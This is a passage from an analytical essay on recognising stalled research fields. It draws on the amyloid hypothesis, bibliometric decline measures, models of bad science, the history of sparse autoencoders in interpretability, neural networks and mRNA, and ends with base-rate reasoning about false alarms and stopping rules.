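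Defenders can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that several of the failed drugs barely tested the theory, because they didn't remove the amyloid. Even if amyloid causes the disease, a drug that leaves it in place shouldn't be expected to work. Santos and da Silva (2026), in *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer’s disease*, compared the scans from the trials. Bapineuzumab, solanezumab and crenezumab cleared no plaque. Gantenerumab cleared a good deal, but only slightly more than a quarter of patients ended up below the usual threshold for having amyloid.

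### Were rival ideas starved of money?

Critics also complain that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis kept others from testing anything else. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT, a medical news site, that researchers with other ideas described decades of rejected papers, lost grants and difficulty finding companies to back them. *Alzheimer Syndrome or Age-Related Dementia*, a critical history from 2025, describes how billions of dollars went into research shaped by the hypothesis.

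These accounts make it likely that some people had trouble getting funded because their ideas were unpopular, though rejected researchers in any field may blame prejudice when the proposal was weak. The accounts don't show how much faster the field would have moved if these people had been funded, because nobody knows what the missing trials would have found.

Defenders point out that the rivals that did get large trials have mostly failed too. Bernath, Brosch and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Cochrane review*, list statins, anti-inflammatory drugs, drugs against tau, and the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide. This is fair, though an idea that had been underfunded for years might reach a large trial underdeveloped, or never reach one. Smith (2026), in *World Alzheimer Report 2026*, reports 158 drugs in 192 trials, and according to Bernath and colleagues they address 18 disease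 processes. This wide range is evidence against a monopoly now, but it is weak evidence about the 1990s and 2000s.

### A small benefit

Two newer antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, cleared most of the amyloid and slowed the disease. Each drug's trial used an 18-point scale of dementia severity, on which higher scores are worse. Over about 18 months, patients' scores rose 0.45 points (27%) less on lecanemab than on placebo. On donanemab, scores rose 0.70 points (29%) less than on placebo among all patients, and 0.67 points (36%) less among those with low or medium levels of tau. The FDA fully approved lecanemab in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease*.

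If decline is steady, a 27% slowing means that a patient treated for 18 months declines about as much as she would have in 13 months without the drug. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on values. The drugs require regular infusions and brain scans, and they can cause brain swelling, which appeared on the scans of 12.6% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab. Most cases cause no symptoms, but a few patients have died.

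Hardy (2025), in *Alzheimer's Disease*, calls the two drugs a "turning point" for both understanding and treating the disease. He helped propose the amyloid hypothesis in 1992, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also describes the treatments as imperfect and says researchers need to find out why patients continue to decline.

### The dispute over the 2026 review

In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews of medical evidence, published a review of 17 trials of seven amyloid antibodies, with 20,342 participants. It concluded that the drugs' average effect on memory and thinking after 18 months was trivial, that removing amyloid doesn't seem to bring a meaningful benefit, and that future research should look at other mechanisms.

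Bernath and colleagues objected that the review had averaged two drugs that work with older ones that don't. Such an average could mislead. If two drugs each improve a score by 0.5 points and five have no effect, the average improvement is 0.14 points, which is not the effect of any of the seven. They also argued that 18 months is too short for a disease that develops over decades.

Another group of critics also objected to the averaging, in a letter Cochrane published in October 2026. The review team replied that all the drugs share a target and that readers can see the results for each one. They added that even the best drugs fall short of the smallest difference patients would consider important. Cochrane editors Lasserson and Sarkar (2026) summarise this exchange in *Competing values, conflicting views* and stand by the review.

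Santos and da Silva's analysis seems to us the most useful, because it separates two questions. They accept the review's estimate of the average benefit but reject its conclusion about removing amyloid, since four of the seven drugs in the average removed no plaque or removed it incompletely. They also show that critics overstate how much the averaging matters. An earlier analysis of only lecanemab and aducanumab found effects between about a sixth and a quarter larger than the review's, which is still small. (It didn't include donanemab.)

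They also cite a better test of the theory, which compares how much amyloid each drug removes with how much it slows the disease. One such analysis estimates a benefit of roughly 0.06 points for every 10 units of amyloid removed. Lecanemab removed about 59 units, which predicts a benefit of 0.35 points, and donanemab removed about 88, which predicts 0.53. Both drugs did slightly better in their trials. These figures suggest that amyloid contributes to the disease. But patients in the donanemab trial started with only about 100 units, so by this estimate removing all their amyloid would gain them about 0.6 points in 18 months. The estimate also assumes that the drugs work only by removing amyloid, and it could be too high if patients who developed brain swelling guessed they were on the real drug.

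The amyloid theory of Alzheimer's disease may be partly right and still have been a poor basis for seeking a treatment that stops the disease. Its defenders think patients get amyloid-removing drugs too late, because amyloid can start to build up 25 years before symptoms. This could be another excuse, but it makes the testable prediction that removing amyloid before symptoms appear should help much more. Trials of lecanemab and donanemab in people with amyloid but no symptoms are checking this.

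Results from November 2026 gave both sides of the amyloid debate new evidence. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) reports that lecanemab's effect may last for five years, although patients on placebo could switch to the drug after 18 months, so the later years have no randomised comparison. Bone's *Investigational Alzheimer’s drug slows rate of cognitive decline, study suggests* (2026) describes CELIA, a mid-stage trial in which a drug that lowers tau production reduced the decline in some mental abilities by more than half over two years. If a larger trial confirms the result, targeting tau will have produced a larger benefit than targeting amyloid has so far, though the amyloid hypothesis has always held that tau does some of the damage.

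## Do publication data reveal a stall, and why do researchers stay in a stalled field?

Franklin and colleagues had to pool 365 studies to show that suicide prediction had stalled. Publication databases might reveal a stall with less work, since they already cover every field. Several teams have searched them for signs that science is slowing down.

### Citations in crowded fields

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans studied 1.8 billion citations to about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, across 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they calculated how unequally citations were spread, how much the list of the 50 most-cited papers changed by the next year, and what share of new papers ever reached the top 0.1%.

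In larger fields, the most-cited papers took a larger share of citations, the list of those papers changed less, and new papers rarely joined it. ZME Science's *There are more studies than ever but innovation is lagging* gives figures for electrical engineering. When the field published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% received around 9% of citations and the bottom half received 44%. At more than 100,000 papers a year, those shares were almost 17% and 20%.

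Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. In the first, readers have too many papers to judge each new idea on its merits, so they relate it to work they already know, and researchers learn to present their own work that way. In the second, new ideas arrive so quickly that none holds people's attention long enough to spread.

Fields usually grow as they age, so age rather than size might explain the pattern. Chu and Evans say in their *Supplementary Information* that they can't rule this out directly. But when they accounted for the year, a tenfold increase in papers still made the top-50 list more stable, by about as much as 15 years of ageing did.

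A stable list of most-cited papers may also be harmless. Physics Today's *It’s all too much* points out that many of the most-cited papers describe useful techniques, such as a 1951 method for measuring protein, rather than revolutionary theories. Chu (2022), in *Too many papers?*, asks whether fields are stuck and notes that the most-cited paper in molecular biology hasn't changed since 1982. That paper, by Marion Bradford, also describes a way to measure protein, and biologists may keep citing it simply because the method works.

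Someone could calculate these measures for a single field, but the results would show what its researchers pay attention to, not whether they are getting closer to their goal. A field might cite the same papers for thirty years because its standard method is excellent or because it is stuck on a bad one.

### The disruption index

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, asked whether new work replaces what came before it. They used the CD index, which looks at papers published in the five years after the one being scored:

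CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the scored paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the scored paper. Suppose five later papers cite only the scored paper, two cite both, and three cite only the references. The score is (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3. A score of 1 means that all the later papers counted cite the scored paper and none of its references, and −1 means that they all cite both.

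Park and colleagues scored almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad area of research.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues trace most of this fall to faulty records. If a database loses the reference list of the paper in the example, the two papers that cited both it and its references now seem to cite only it, and the three that cited only its references are no longer counted. The score becomes 7 / 7 = 1. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 from the original charts, although they remained in the analysis. In a similar database, 97% of the papers with this score had no references on record. Holst and colleagues checked 100 of the papers with no recorded references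 and found that 93 did cite earlier work.

Such errors became rarer over time, and that alone can create a decline. If the true average is always 0 and the share of papers with lost references falls from 10% to 2%, the measured average falls from 0.10 to 0.02. When Holst and colleagues removed the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

Park and colleagues had run a null control that shuffled the citations at random but kept each paper's number of references and citations. Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell almost as much in the shuffled data as in the real data. Random citations can't become less disruptive, so most of the fall must have been caused by something other than a decline in disruptiveness.

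In a 2025 reply, Park and colleagues argued that their critics' regression still shows a highly significant decline, and that the critics' main database has nearly three times as many papers without references as the original database. They also consider the remaining decline large enough to matter. Meehl's objection to significance tests applies, since the data cover tens of millions of papers. Some decline may be real, but the headline figure of more than 90% is not a reliable estimate of it.

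The index would be even less reliable for a single field, where a few faulty records could move the average. It also doesn't measure progress toward a goal. People who cite BERT, the language model that ended the long plateau in document ranking, often also cite the earlier work on transformers that it built on. This lowers BERT's score, however much it improved search.

### Research effort and results

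Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared results with the effort that produced them:

research productivity = yearly growth in output / effective number of researchers

They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Their best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or about 35% growth a year with continuous compounding. Over the same period, research effort grew 18-fold. If effort in 1971 counts as 1, productivity (growth divided by effort) fell from 0.35 to 0.35 / 18 ≈ 0.02, halving about every ten years.

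This method can be applied to a single field only if that field already has a good measure of output. Even then, low productivity isn't the same as a stall. Chip engineers, for example, kept doubling the number of transistors, though at a rising cost. The result also depends on treating percentage growth as the output. The number of transistors added each year grew more than a millionfold, so by that count each researcher achieved far more than before. Funders can still use the ratio as a warning that the next doubling will probably cost more than the last.

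### More papers

The number of papers is the easiest figure to find and probably the least informative. The preprint server arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). 闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet QbitAI that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over those two years, while the other categories roughly doubled.

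AI tools now do part of the research and writing, so some of the extra papers may report real progress that researchers made faster. But Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and describes single studies split into several articles. In October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month as a stopgap. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting.

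A falling count of papers is hard to interpret too, because researchers may leave a field when they have solved its problem or when they are bored with it, as Meehl said of soft psychology. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, a study of 1.5 million arXiv papers, found that 91% of fields fitted the same kind of curve as they grew and declined.

### How weak methods spread

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) used a simulation to show how researchers could stay in a stalled field while their methods got worse, even if every researcher is honest.

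The simulation has 100 laboratories. Each has a *power*, W, which is its chance of detecting a true effect, and a level of *effort*, e, from 1 to 100, which is how much care it takes to avoid false positives. Careful work is slower, so in each round a laboratory starts a study with probability

1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

If its hypothesis is false, the laboratory wrongly confirms it with probability

W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

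One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With power fixed at 0.8, the formulas give these results:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (starting value) | 0.62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

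After each round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten more, and the one with the most credit for publications founds a new laboratory, which copies its parent's level of effort, occasionally with a small random change. Less careful laboratories publish more and so found more new ones, even though nobody decides to be careless. By the end of a million rounds, average effort had collapsed and most published findings were false.

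Smaldino and McElreath then had their simulated laboratories repeat one another's work. When a replication failed, the original laboratory lost 100 times the credit it had gained from the finding. This slowed the decline in effort, but effort fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications, because some careless laboratories were never caught and did best.

Smaldino and McElreath (2023) later corrected a coding error that affected a run in which laboratories could change how often they replicated, and said their conclusions stand. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes how another team had tried to rebuild the model without Smaldino and McElreath's knowledge.

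A simulation can only show that the explanation is possible, but evidence from real science gives it some support. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, with no upward trend, although Jacob Cohen had published a well-known warning about low power in 1962. Evolutionary biologists hired by France's national research centre in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications, while those hired in 2013 had 22, so competition for jobs had grown.

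The model's most important assumption is that researchers are rewarded for publications whether or not the findings are right. This is much less true of a contest such as CASP, where a team that submits bad protein structures gets a bad score. The assumption fits document retrieval better, because selection there would have favoured weak baselines, which let researchers show a publishable gain more quickly.

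### Failures that nobody publishes

Researchers may also stay because they can't see how often others have failed. Annie Franco and colleagues (2014) followed social science experiments that had gone through one funded programme, so they knew about the unpublished ones. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Many null results were therefore lost before any journal could reject them.

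In the earlier example of a new method, the probability that the method was useful started at 0.60, each success multiplied the odds by 5, and each failure multiplied them by about 0.56. Suppose 30 teams test a useless method, three succeed by luck, and only those three publish. A reader who doesn't account for the unpublished failures will be more than 99% sure that the method is useful. If all 30 teams had published, the reader would put the probability at practically zero.

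One remedy is the *registered report*, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* cites a study that found many more negative results in registered reports than in the general literature. The paper also notes that negative results may bring less prestige even when journals accept them, so researchers could still have little reason to write them up.

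### After a leading scientist dies

Established researchers may also keep newcomers out, as critics say happened in amyloid research. Comparing fields with and without a dominant figure can't easily test this, because the fields differ in other ways. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) instead used the early deaths of such figures as a natural experiment.

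The researchers identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that compares the topics of papers to find the articles most closely related to each scientist's recent work, which gave 3,076 small subfields. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive, matched on factors such as the scientist's age and the number of citations to the paper used to find the subfield. They then measured the change in publication output after each death and subtracted the change over the same years in the comparison subfields. For example, if output rose by 2% in the subfields where a scientist had died and fell by 6% in the comparison subfields, the estimated effect would be about 8%.

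| Papers in the subfield, leaving out the dead scientist's own | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| By former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, in the top 1% by citations | +38% |
| By everyone else, in the bottom quarter by citations | −3% (could be chance) |

The newcomers mostly came from outside the subfield and were not the dead scientist's established rivals. They worked on the subfield's central topics but relied on newer sources, and they mostly did not overturn earlier findings.

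Few of the scientists could have blocked newcomers directly. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel that judged government grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure, because the increase was larger where the scientist had been more eminent. The increase also seemed smaller where former collaborators sat on grant panels or the subfield was close-knit, but most of those differences could be due to chance.

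This is good evidence that prominent people influence who enters a field, but weaker evidence that they hold the field back. The comparison leaves out the papers the scientist would have written, so it doesn't show that the subfield did better overall. Citations are also only a proxy for progress on a disease. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying the results outside the life sciences, where research is organised differently.

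### The cost of leaving

A researcher who thinks her field has stalled may still have good personal reasons to stay. She has spent years learning its techniques, her equipment may be useless elsewhere, and the people who review her grant applications know her for this work. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) studied how biomedical scientists responded to grants for particular topics and found that it took a lot of money to move them even slightly from their usual work.

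Their caution may be justified. Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, analysed millions of papers and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier topics, the less impact their new work had. This is compatible with the success of the outsiders after a leading scientist's death, because a few newcomers can do very influential work even if the average move lowers impact.

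Some members of a stalled field may therefore know that it has stalled and still publish as usual. Others may stay because they enjoy the work. Some interpretability researchers think that too many of their colleagues follow their curiosity for this reason.

### When some people should stay

Staying can also be good for science. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a community often does best if some members work on an approach that nearly everyone considers less promising. An extra person may add much more to a neglected approach than to a crowded one.

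In an invented example, ten researchers can choose between two methods. If all ten use method A, it succeeds with probability 0.70. If eight use A and two use method B, A succeeds with probability 0.68 and B with 0.18. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one method succeeds is

1 − (0.32 × 0.82) ≈ 0.74

Ten researchers may all agree that A is the better method, but if they all choose it for that reason, they are less likely to solve the problem.

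Kitcher pointed out that ambition can help. Suppose each successful method earns one prize, and everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning. If all ten scientists work on A, each has a 7% chance. If two of them work on B instead, those two each have a 9% chance, so self-interest alone can lead them to the less promising method. The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation are no more selfish than Kitcher's scientists, but the simulation rewards them for publishing rather than for solving the problem.

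Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) describes how most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. In Zollman's models, scientists who all see one another's results at once can abandon a good idea together after some misleading evidence. Slower communication or some stubbornness can prevent this, but too much of both stops the group from ever agreeing. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues (2017) found that slower communication helps only when the problem is hard, for instance because the two options are nearly equally good.

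These arguments support a minority that keeps an unpopular idea alive, but not a majority that stays with a popular method after it has stopped working. When the Google DeepMind team moved away from sparse autoencoders, it was probably useful that some other researchers continued working on them. If nearly everyone had continued, that would have been much harder to justify, because too few people would have been working on the alternatives.

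## Which signs could have given earlier warning, and how often do they mislead?

It would be unfair to blame people for staying with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) if they had no way to know that the method was doing badly. Critics of various fields have pointed to six signs of a stall:

- Nobody has said what would count as success.
- Nobody compares the method with simple baselines.
- Meaningless versions of the method score well.
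- Nobody outside the field uses it.
- Its gains vanish under stronger tests.
- Its supporters restate their goal more modestly.

SAEs showed all six signs to some degree. People may have been able to check for each sign long before anyone first reported it.

### Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

When Bricken and colleagues published their SAE paper on 4 October 2023, they said they had no satisfactory measure of success. They had tried to build one from information theory, reasoning that the best dictionary would describe the activations most briefly, but its results did not generally match their own judgement of which features made sense. Instead, they relied on inspecting features by eye, counting how often features were active, measuring reconstruction error, and using toy models whose true features they knew.

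Bricken and colleagues also listed what a good dictionary would let people do, such as monitor a network for a particular feature or change its behaviour predictably. Researchers could already attempt both with linear probes and steering vectors, so they could have started comparing the methods in autumn 2023. Bricken's team mainly compared their features with single neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), published a month earlier, reported that SAEs beat other methods at pinpointing the features involved in a task, but this is something only interpretability researchers would want to do.

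On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, who had long asked interpretability researchers to try engineering tasks, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. The paper came out on 21 May. In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, Casper judged that it had done the first three things on the list, including having people check by eye whether features made sense, but none of the other seven, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as existing methods could.

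Casper had given probabilities for ten things the paper might do. He scored it by adding 1 − p points for each thing it did, where p was his probability, and subtracting p for each thing it didn't do. The total, −0.74, equals the three successes minus the sum of the ten probabilities, so he had expected 3.74 successes and the paper fell only slightly short. His suspicion that the work might be "safety washing" rested much more on what Anthropic had not tried than on this shortfall.

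One reader replied that the paper had used its features to steer a model, which was surely practical. Casper answered that Anthropic hadn't chosen the desired changes in advance or compared SAEs with existing ways of making them. Another reader thought showing that SAEs worked on a large model was valuable enough, since outsiders couldn't run that experiment, but was willing to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on testing robustness within a year. The prediction site Manifold ran a market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, with a deadline of 26 May 2025. The answer was no, but this is weak evidence because seven accomplishments would have given the same answer.

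In "The Next Five Hurdles", published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah listed five problems and contrasted them with those he would have listed a year earlier. A new list may mean that a field has solved its old problems, or that it is working on problems it created, as Lakatos said of Carnap. The August 2024 *Circuits Updates* introduced tests of how interpretable SAE features were, ten months after Bricken and colleagues had asked for better measures, though a feature can be easy to interpret without being useful.

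The comparisons with outside methods came between October 2024 and March 2025, and Heap and colleagues reported their results on random networks in January 2025. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, someone doubted the bad news because half of mechanistic interpretability was SAE research, and "it seems unlikely to me that so many talented people went astray". Popularity is weak evidence when most of those people joined because of the same few papers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it could measure on proxy tasks.

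| Sign | First reported | Earliest possible check | Delay | How much is hindsight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold for success | October 2023 | October 2023 | None | None |
| No comparison with simple baselines | May 2024 | October 2023 | 7 months | Little: critics had asked for such tests for years |
| Random networks score well | January 2025 | October 2023 | 15 months | Some: a similar control on a tiny model had seemed reassuring |
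| Partly random SAEs score well | February 2026 | October 2023 | 28 months | Much: the control is simple, but someone had to think of it |
| No competitive use outside the field | May 2024 | May 2024 | None | Some: few methods have outside uses after seven months |
| Gains vanish against stronger baselines | February 2025 | October 2024 | 4 months | Little: the reported gain was itself new |
| More modest goal | December 2025 | December 2025 | None | Not an early warning, since it followed the failed tests |

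Computing requirements don't explain the longest delay. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their sparse autoencoders (SAEs), including the partly random ones, in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Two of their measures, automated description scores and explained variance, were available in 2023, although some of their other tests came later.

A negative result in 2023 might not have persuaded many people, because supporters could reasonably have blamed small or badly trained SAEs. That explanation became weaker in the summer of 2024, when Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs. Convincing comparisons were possible from about August, but the main ones appeared in February and March 2025. The avoidable delay was probably about seven months, or up to seventeen if rough tests in October 2023 would have been enough. This is short compared with document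 retrieval, where researchers made weak comparisons for a decade before the 2009 audit.

### A later success for the method

SAEs have since clearly outperformed other methods in at least one comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used them to match mathematics written in the proof-checking language Lean 4 with its counterparts in three other proof languages. SAE features beat dense vectors, which don't limit how many numbers are active, by 0.03, 0.14 and 0.30 on the matching score. They also beat comparing the text directly by 0.15 to 0.17. But when matching programs across programming languages, comparing the text beat SAEs in all seven languages.

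*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reported less success in searching medical literature. With 64 active features, an SAE built on Google's Gemini embeddings scored 58.1 on one collection, compared with 52.8 for the original embeddings, but it did worse than the originals on the other five. So the negative results of 2025 held for most tasks but did not prove that SAEs were useless. A researcher who had abandoned SAEs completely in March 2025 would have missed the result on proofs.

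### Neural networks in the 1970s

Other methods have recovered from much worse positions. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns. Newspapers reported that the US Navy expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons had serious limits.

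A single unit with two inputs shows the problem. It outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

and 0 otherwise, where w₁, w₂ and the threshold t are numbers it learns. Suppose it has to output 1 when exactly one input is 1. With both inputs at 0 it must output 0, so t can't be negative. With only one input at 1 it must output 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, and so greater than t, which means that the unit also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. No amount of training can fix this.

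A two-layer network can solve the problem if someone sets its weights by hand. Researchers had no widely known way to train such networks, and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would not overcome the limits. In the 1970s most money and attention went to other kinds of AI.

Supporters could have pointed out that the proof applied to one design and that the specific obstacle remaining was the lack of a training method for several layers. They could also have pointed to engineers who were successfully using a related learning rule, published by Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff in 1960, to remove noise from signals. In 1974 Paul Werbos described how to train networks with several layers, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986. Someone who said in 1975 that perceptrons had stalled would have been right about the existing machines, but it would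 have been a mistake to extend that judgment to neural networks in general.

### Neural networks around 2000

By the late 1990s many researchers preferred *support vector machines*, which are easier to train and have a firmer mathematical theory. According to a 2003 account by Patrice Simard and colleagues, the organisers of a leading conference noticed in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

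By 2002, anyone who judged neural networks by whether they beat a simpler rival had apparent reason to doubt them. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, the best neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 misread 0.7% of the images. In 2002 Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf lowered the error to 0.56% with a support vector machine, the simpler method.

But supporters had a strong answer in this period, because a system built by LeCun and colleagues was already reading several million bank cheques a day. In 2003 Simard and colleagues also regained the lead on the digits, with an error rate of 0.4%, partly by training on distorted copies of the images. This gave supporters some reason to think that networks would benefit from more data. In 2012 a neural network trained on 1.2 million photographs won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2%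 for the runner-up.

### Messenger RNA

Cells make proteins by following instructions carried by *messenger RNA* (mRNA). If doctors could give patients the right mRNA, the patients' own cells would make a drug or the ingredients of a vaccine. In 1990 Jon Wolff and colleagues injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the protein it coded for. But mRNA breaks down quickly and can set off inflammation.

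Katalin Karikó worked on these problems at the University of Pennsylvania. She repeatedly failed to win grants in the 1990s, and the university demoted her in 1995. In a 2005 paper, she and Drew Weissman showed that replacing one of RNA's building blocks with a slightly altered version largely prevented the inflammatory reaction. The paper attracted little attention at first.

The field's prospects still looked doubtful in 2017. It had no approved product, and the German company CureVac's prostate cancer vaccine had failed to extend patients' lives. The medical news site STAT reported that Moderna, an American company, had put vaccines ahead of more ambitious treatments because repeated doses caused safety problems. This is an example of a field restating its goal more modestly. But in the main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine in 2020, eight vaccinated people fell ill with COVID-19,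 compared with 162 in a placebo group of about the same size. The vaccine therefore prevented about 1 − 8/162 = 95% of cases.

Supporters of mRNA could have pointed to measurable progress on the specific obstacles. Karikó and Weissman had compared altered RNA with ordinary RNA in the same kinds of cell, so they would have seen no difference if the change were useless. In 2012 mRNA vaccines protected mice, ferrets and pigs from influenza. DARPA found the approach promising enough to award Moderna up to $25 million in 2013. Luck also mattered, because without the pandemic nobody would have paid for such large trials so quickly.

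| Sign | Neural networks, 1970s | Neural networks, about 2000 | mRNA, up to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold for success | Yes | No, on shared tests | Partly: clear for vaccines, less so for treatments in general |
| No comparison with simple baselines | No: critics made some, and ordinary programs won | No | No |
| No use outside the field | Mostly | No: banks used them | Yes |
| Gains vanish under stronger tests | Yes | Yes, for a while | Partly: promising cancer results failed in a larger trial |
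| More modest goal | Partly | Partly | Yes |

These entries are judgements, and other people might fill in some cells differently. The table omits null controls because none of the three histories seems to include a meaningless method that scored well. A failed null control also shows something narrower than the other signs do, which is that researchers can't trust a particular score, whether or not the method behind it is any good.

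Lack of outside use was a poor warning sign for mRNA, because nobody can use a medicine before it works safely. Outside use would have been a better guide to neural networks around 2000, when their use in reading cheques was strong evidence that the field had not stalled. In all three cases, supporters could name an obstacle and say how they would know if they had removed it. Asking supporters of a struggling method to do the same may be the best test, though people in fields that failed could often name an obstacle too.

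### How many alarms are false?

Neural networks and mRNA are famous because they succeeded. Many ideas with the same signs failed, and few histories of them exist, so these cases show that false alarms happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

To judge how often a sign misleads, one would need to know what share of fields are stalled and how often the sign appears in stalled fields and in the others. In an invented example, 40 of 100 fields are stalled, and the sign appears in 80% of the stalled fields and 30% of the others.

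| | Stalled | Progressing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| No sign | 8 | 42 | 50 |

Of the 50 fields with the sign, 32 (64%) are stalled, compared with 40% of all fields. The sign is informative, but more than a third of its alarms are false, and it misses eight stalled fields. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 10 of the 100 fields were stalled, the sign would appear in 8 of them and in 27 of the other 90, so only 23% of the fields showing it would be stalled. The sign is also less informative for young fields. If 70% of progressing young fields have no outside users yet, and the original assumptions otherwise hold, the lack of users raises the probability of a stall only from 40% to 43%.

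Combining two signs helps if they are independent. With the original rates, both would appear in about 26 stalled fields and five progressing ones, and 83% of those alarms would be right. But many signs have a common cause. A field that never tests against good baselines is also likely to report gains that vanish when someone does, so seeing both signs adds less evidence than it would if they were independent.

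Whether a false alarm matters depends on what people do about it. Suppose closing a stalled field frees $10 million for better work, while closing a progressing one destroys $50 million of value, net of the money saved. A funder who closed all 50 fields with the sign would gain $320 million from the stalled ones but lose $900 million from the others, and so would do better to ignore the sign.

The funder could do even better by paying for a stronger test. If the test costs $1 million per field, catches 90% of the stalled fields and wrongly identifies 5% of the progressing ones as stalled, the funder gains $288 million, loses $45 million and spends $50 million, for a net gain of $193 million. A sign can therefore justify a closer look at a field even when it is far too unreliable to justify closing it.

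Historians could estimate how often the signs mislead by picking fields at random from, say, 1995 and asking assessors to look for the signs using only documents from that time. Other assessors, who hadn't seen those answers, would judge how far each field had moved toward its stated goal by 2025. This would take a lot of work, and people would disagree about some of the goals, but even rough rates would be better than relying on examples that people remember because of how they ended.

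### Heilmeier's questions

Some arrangements make researchers look for problems on a schedule instead of waiting for a critic to raise them. One example is the Heilmeier questions, which DARPA uses. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, uses a version of them too (ARPA-H, 2024). This shows that officials like the questions, but nobody seems to have compared similar programmes with and without them.

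DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s is a mixed example. It began before Heilmeier became director, but it had the kind of final exam he later asked for. By 1976 a system had to understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target, helped by a grammar that sharply limited what people could say. DARPA still ended the programme. The exam showed what the researchers could do, but not whether Harpy's approach would work for ordinary speech.

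An exam of this kind could have helped with SAEs. If someone had written in October 2023 that SAEs should beat linear probes on most of twenty detection tasks within a year, researchers would have had to run the comparison even if no one was worried.

### Stopping rules

Researchers can also agree in advance when they will stop. In the earlier example of a new method, each failed test multiplied the odds that the method was useful by about 0.56, a number statisticians call a *Bayes factor*. A funder could agree to stop once the odds fell to a tenth of their starting value, which would take four failures in a row. If supporters had said beforehand that they expected the method to pass only a fifth of the tests, it would take twenty failures in a row.

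If the tests are independent and the assumed success rates are right, this rule will wrongly stop at most one useful method in ten, however long the testing continues. Both conditions are big assumptions in a young field.

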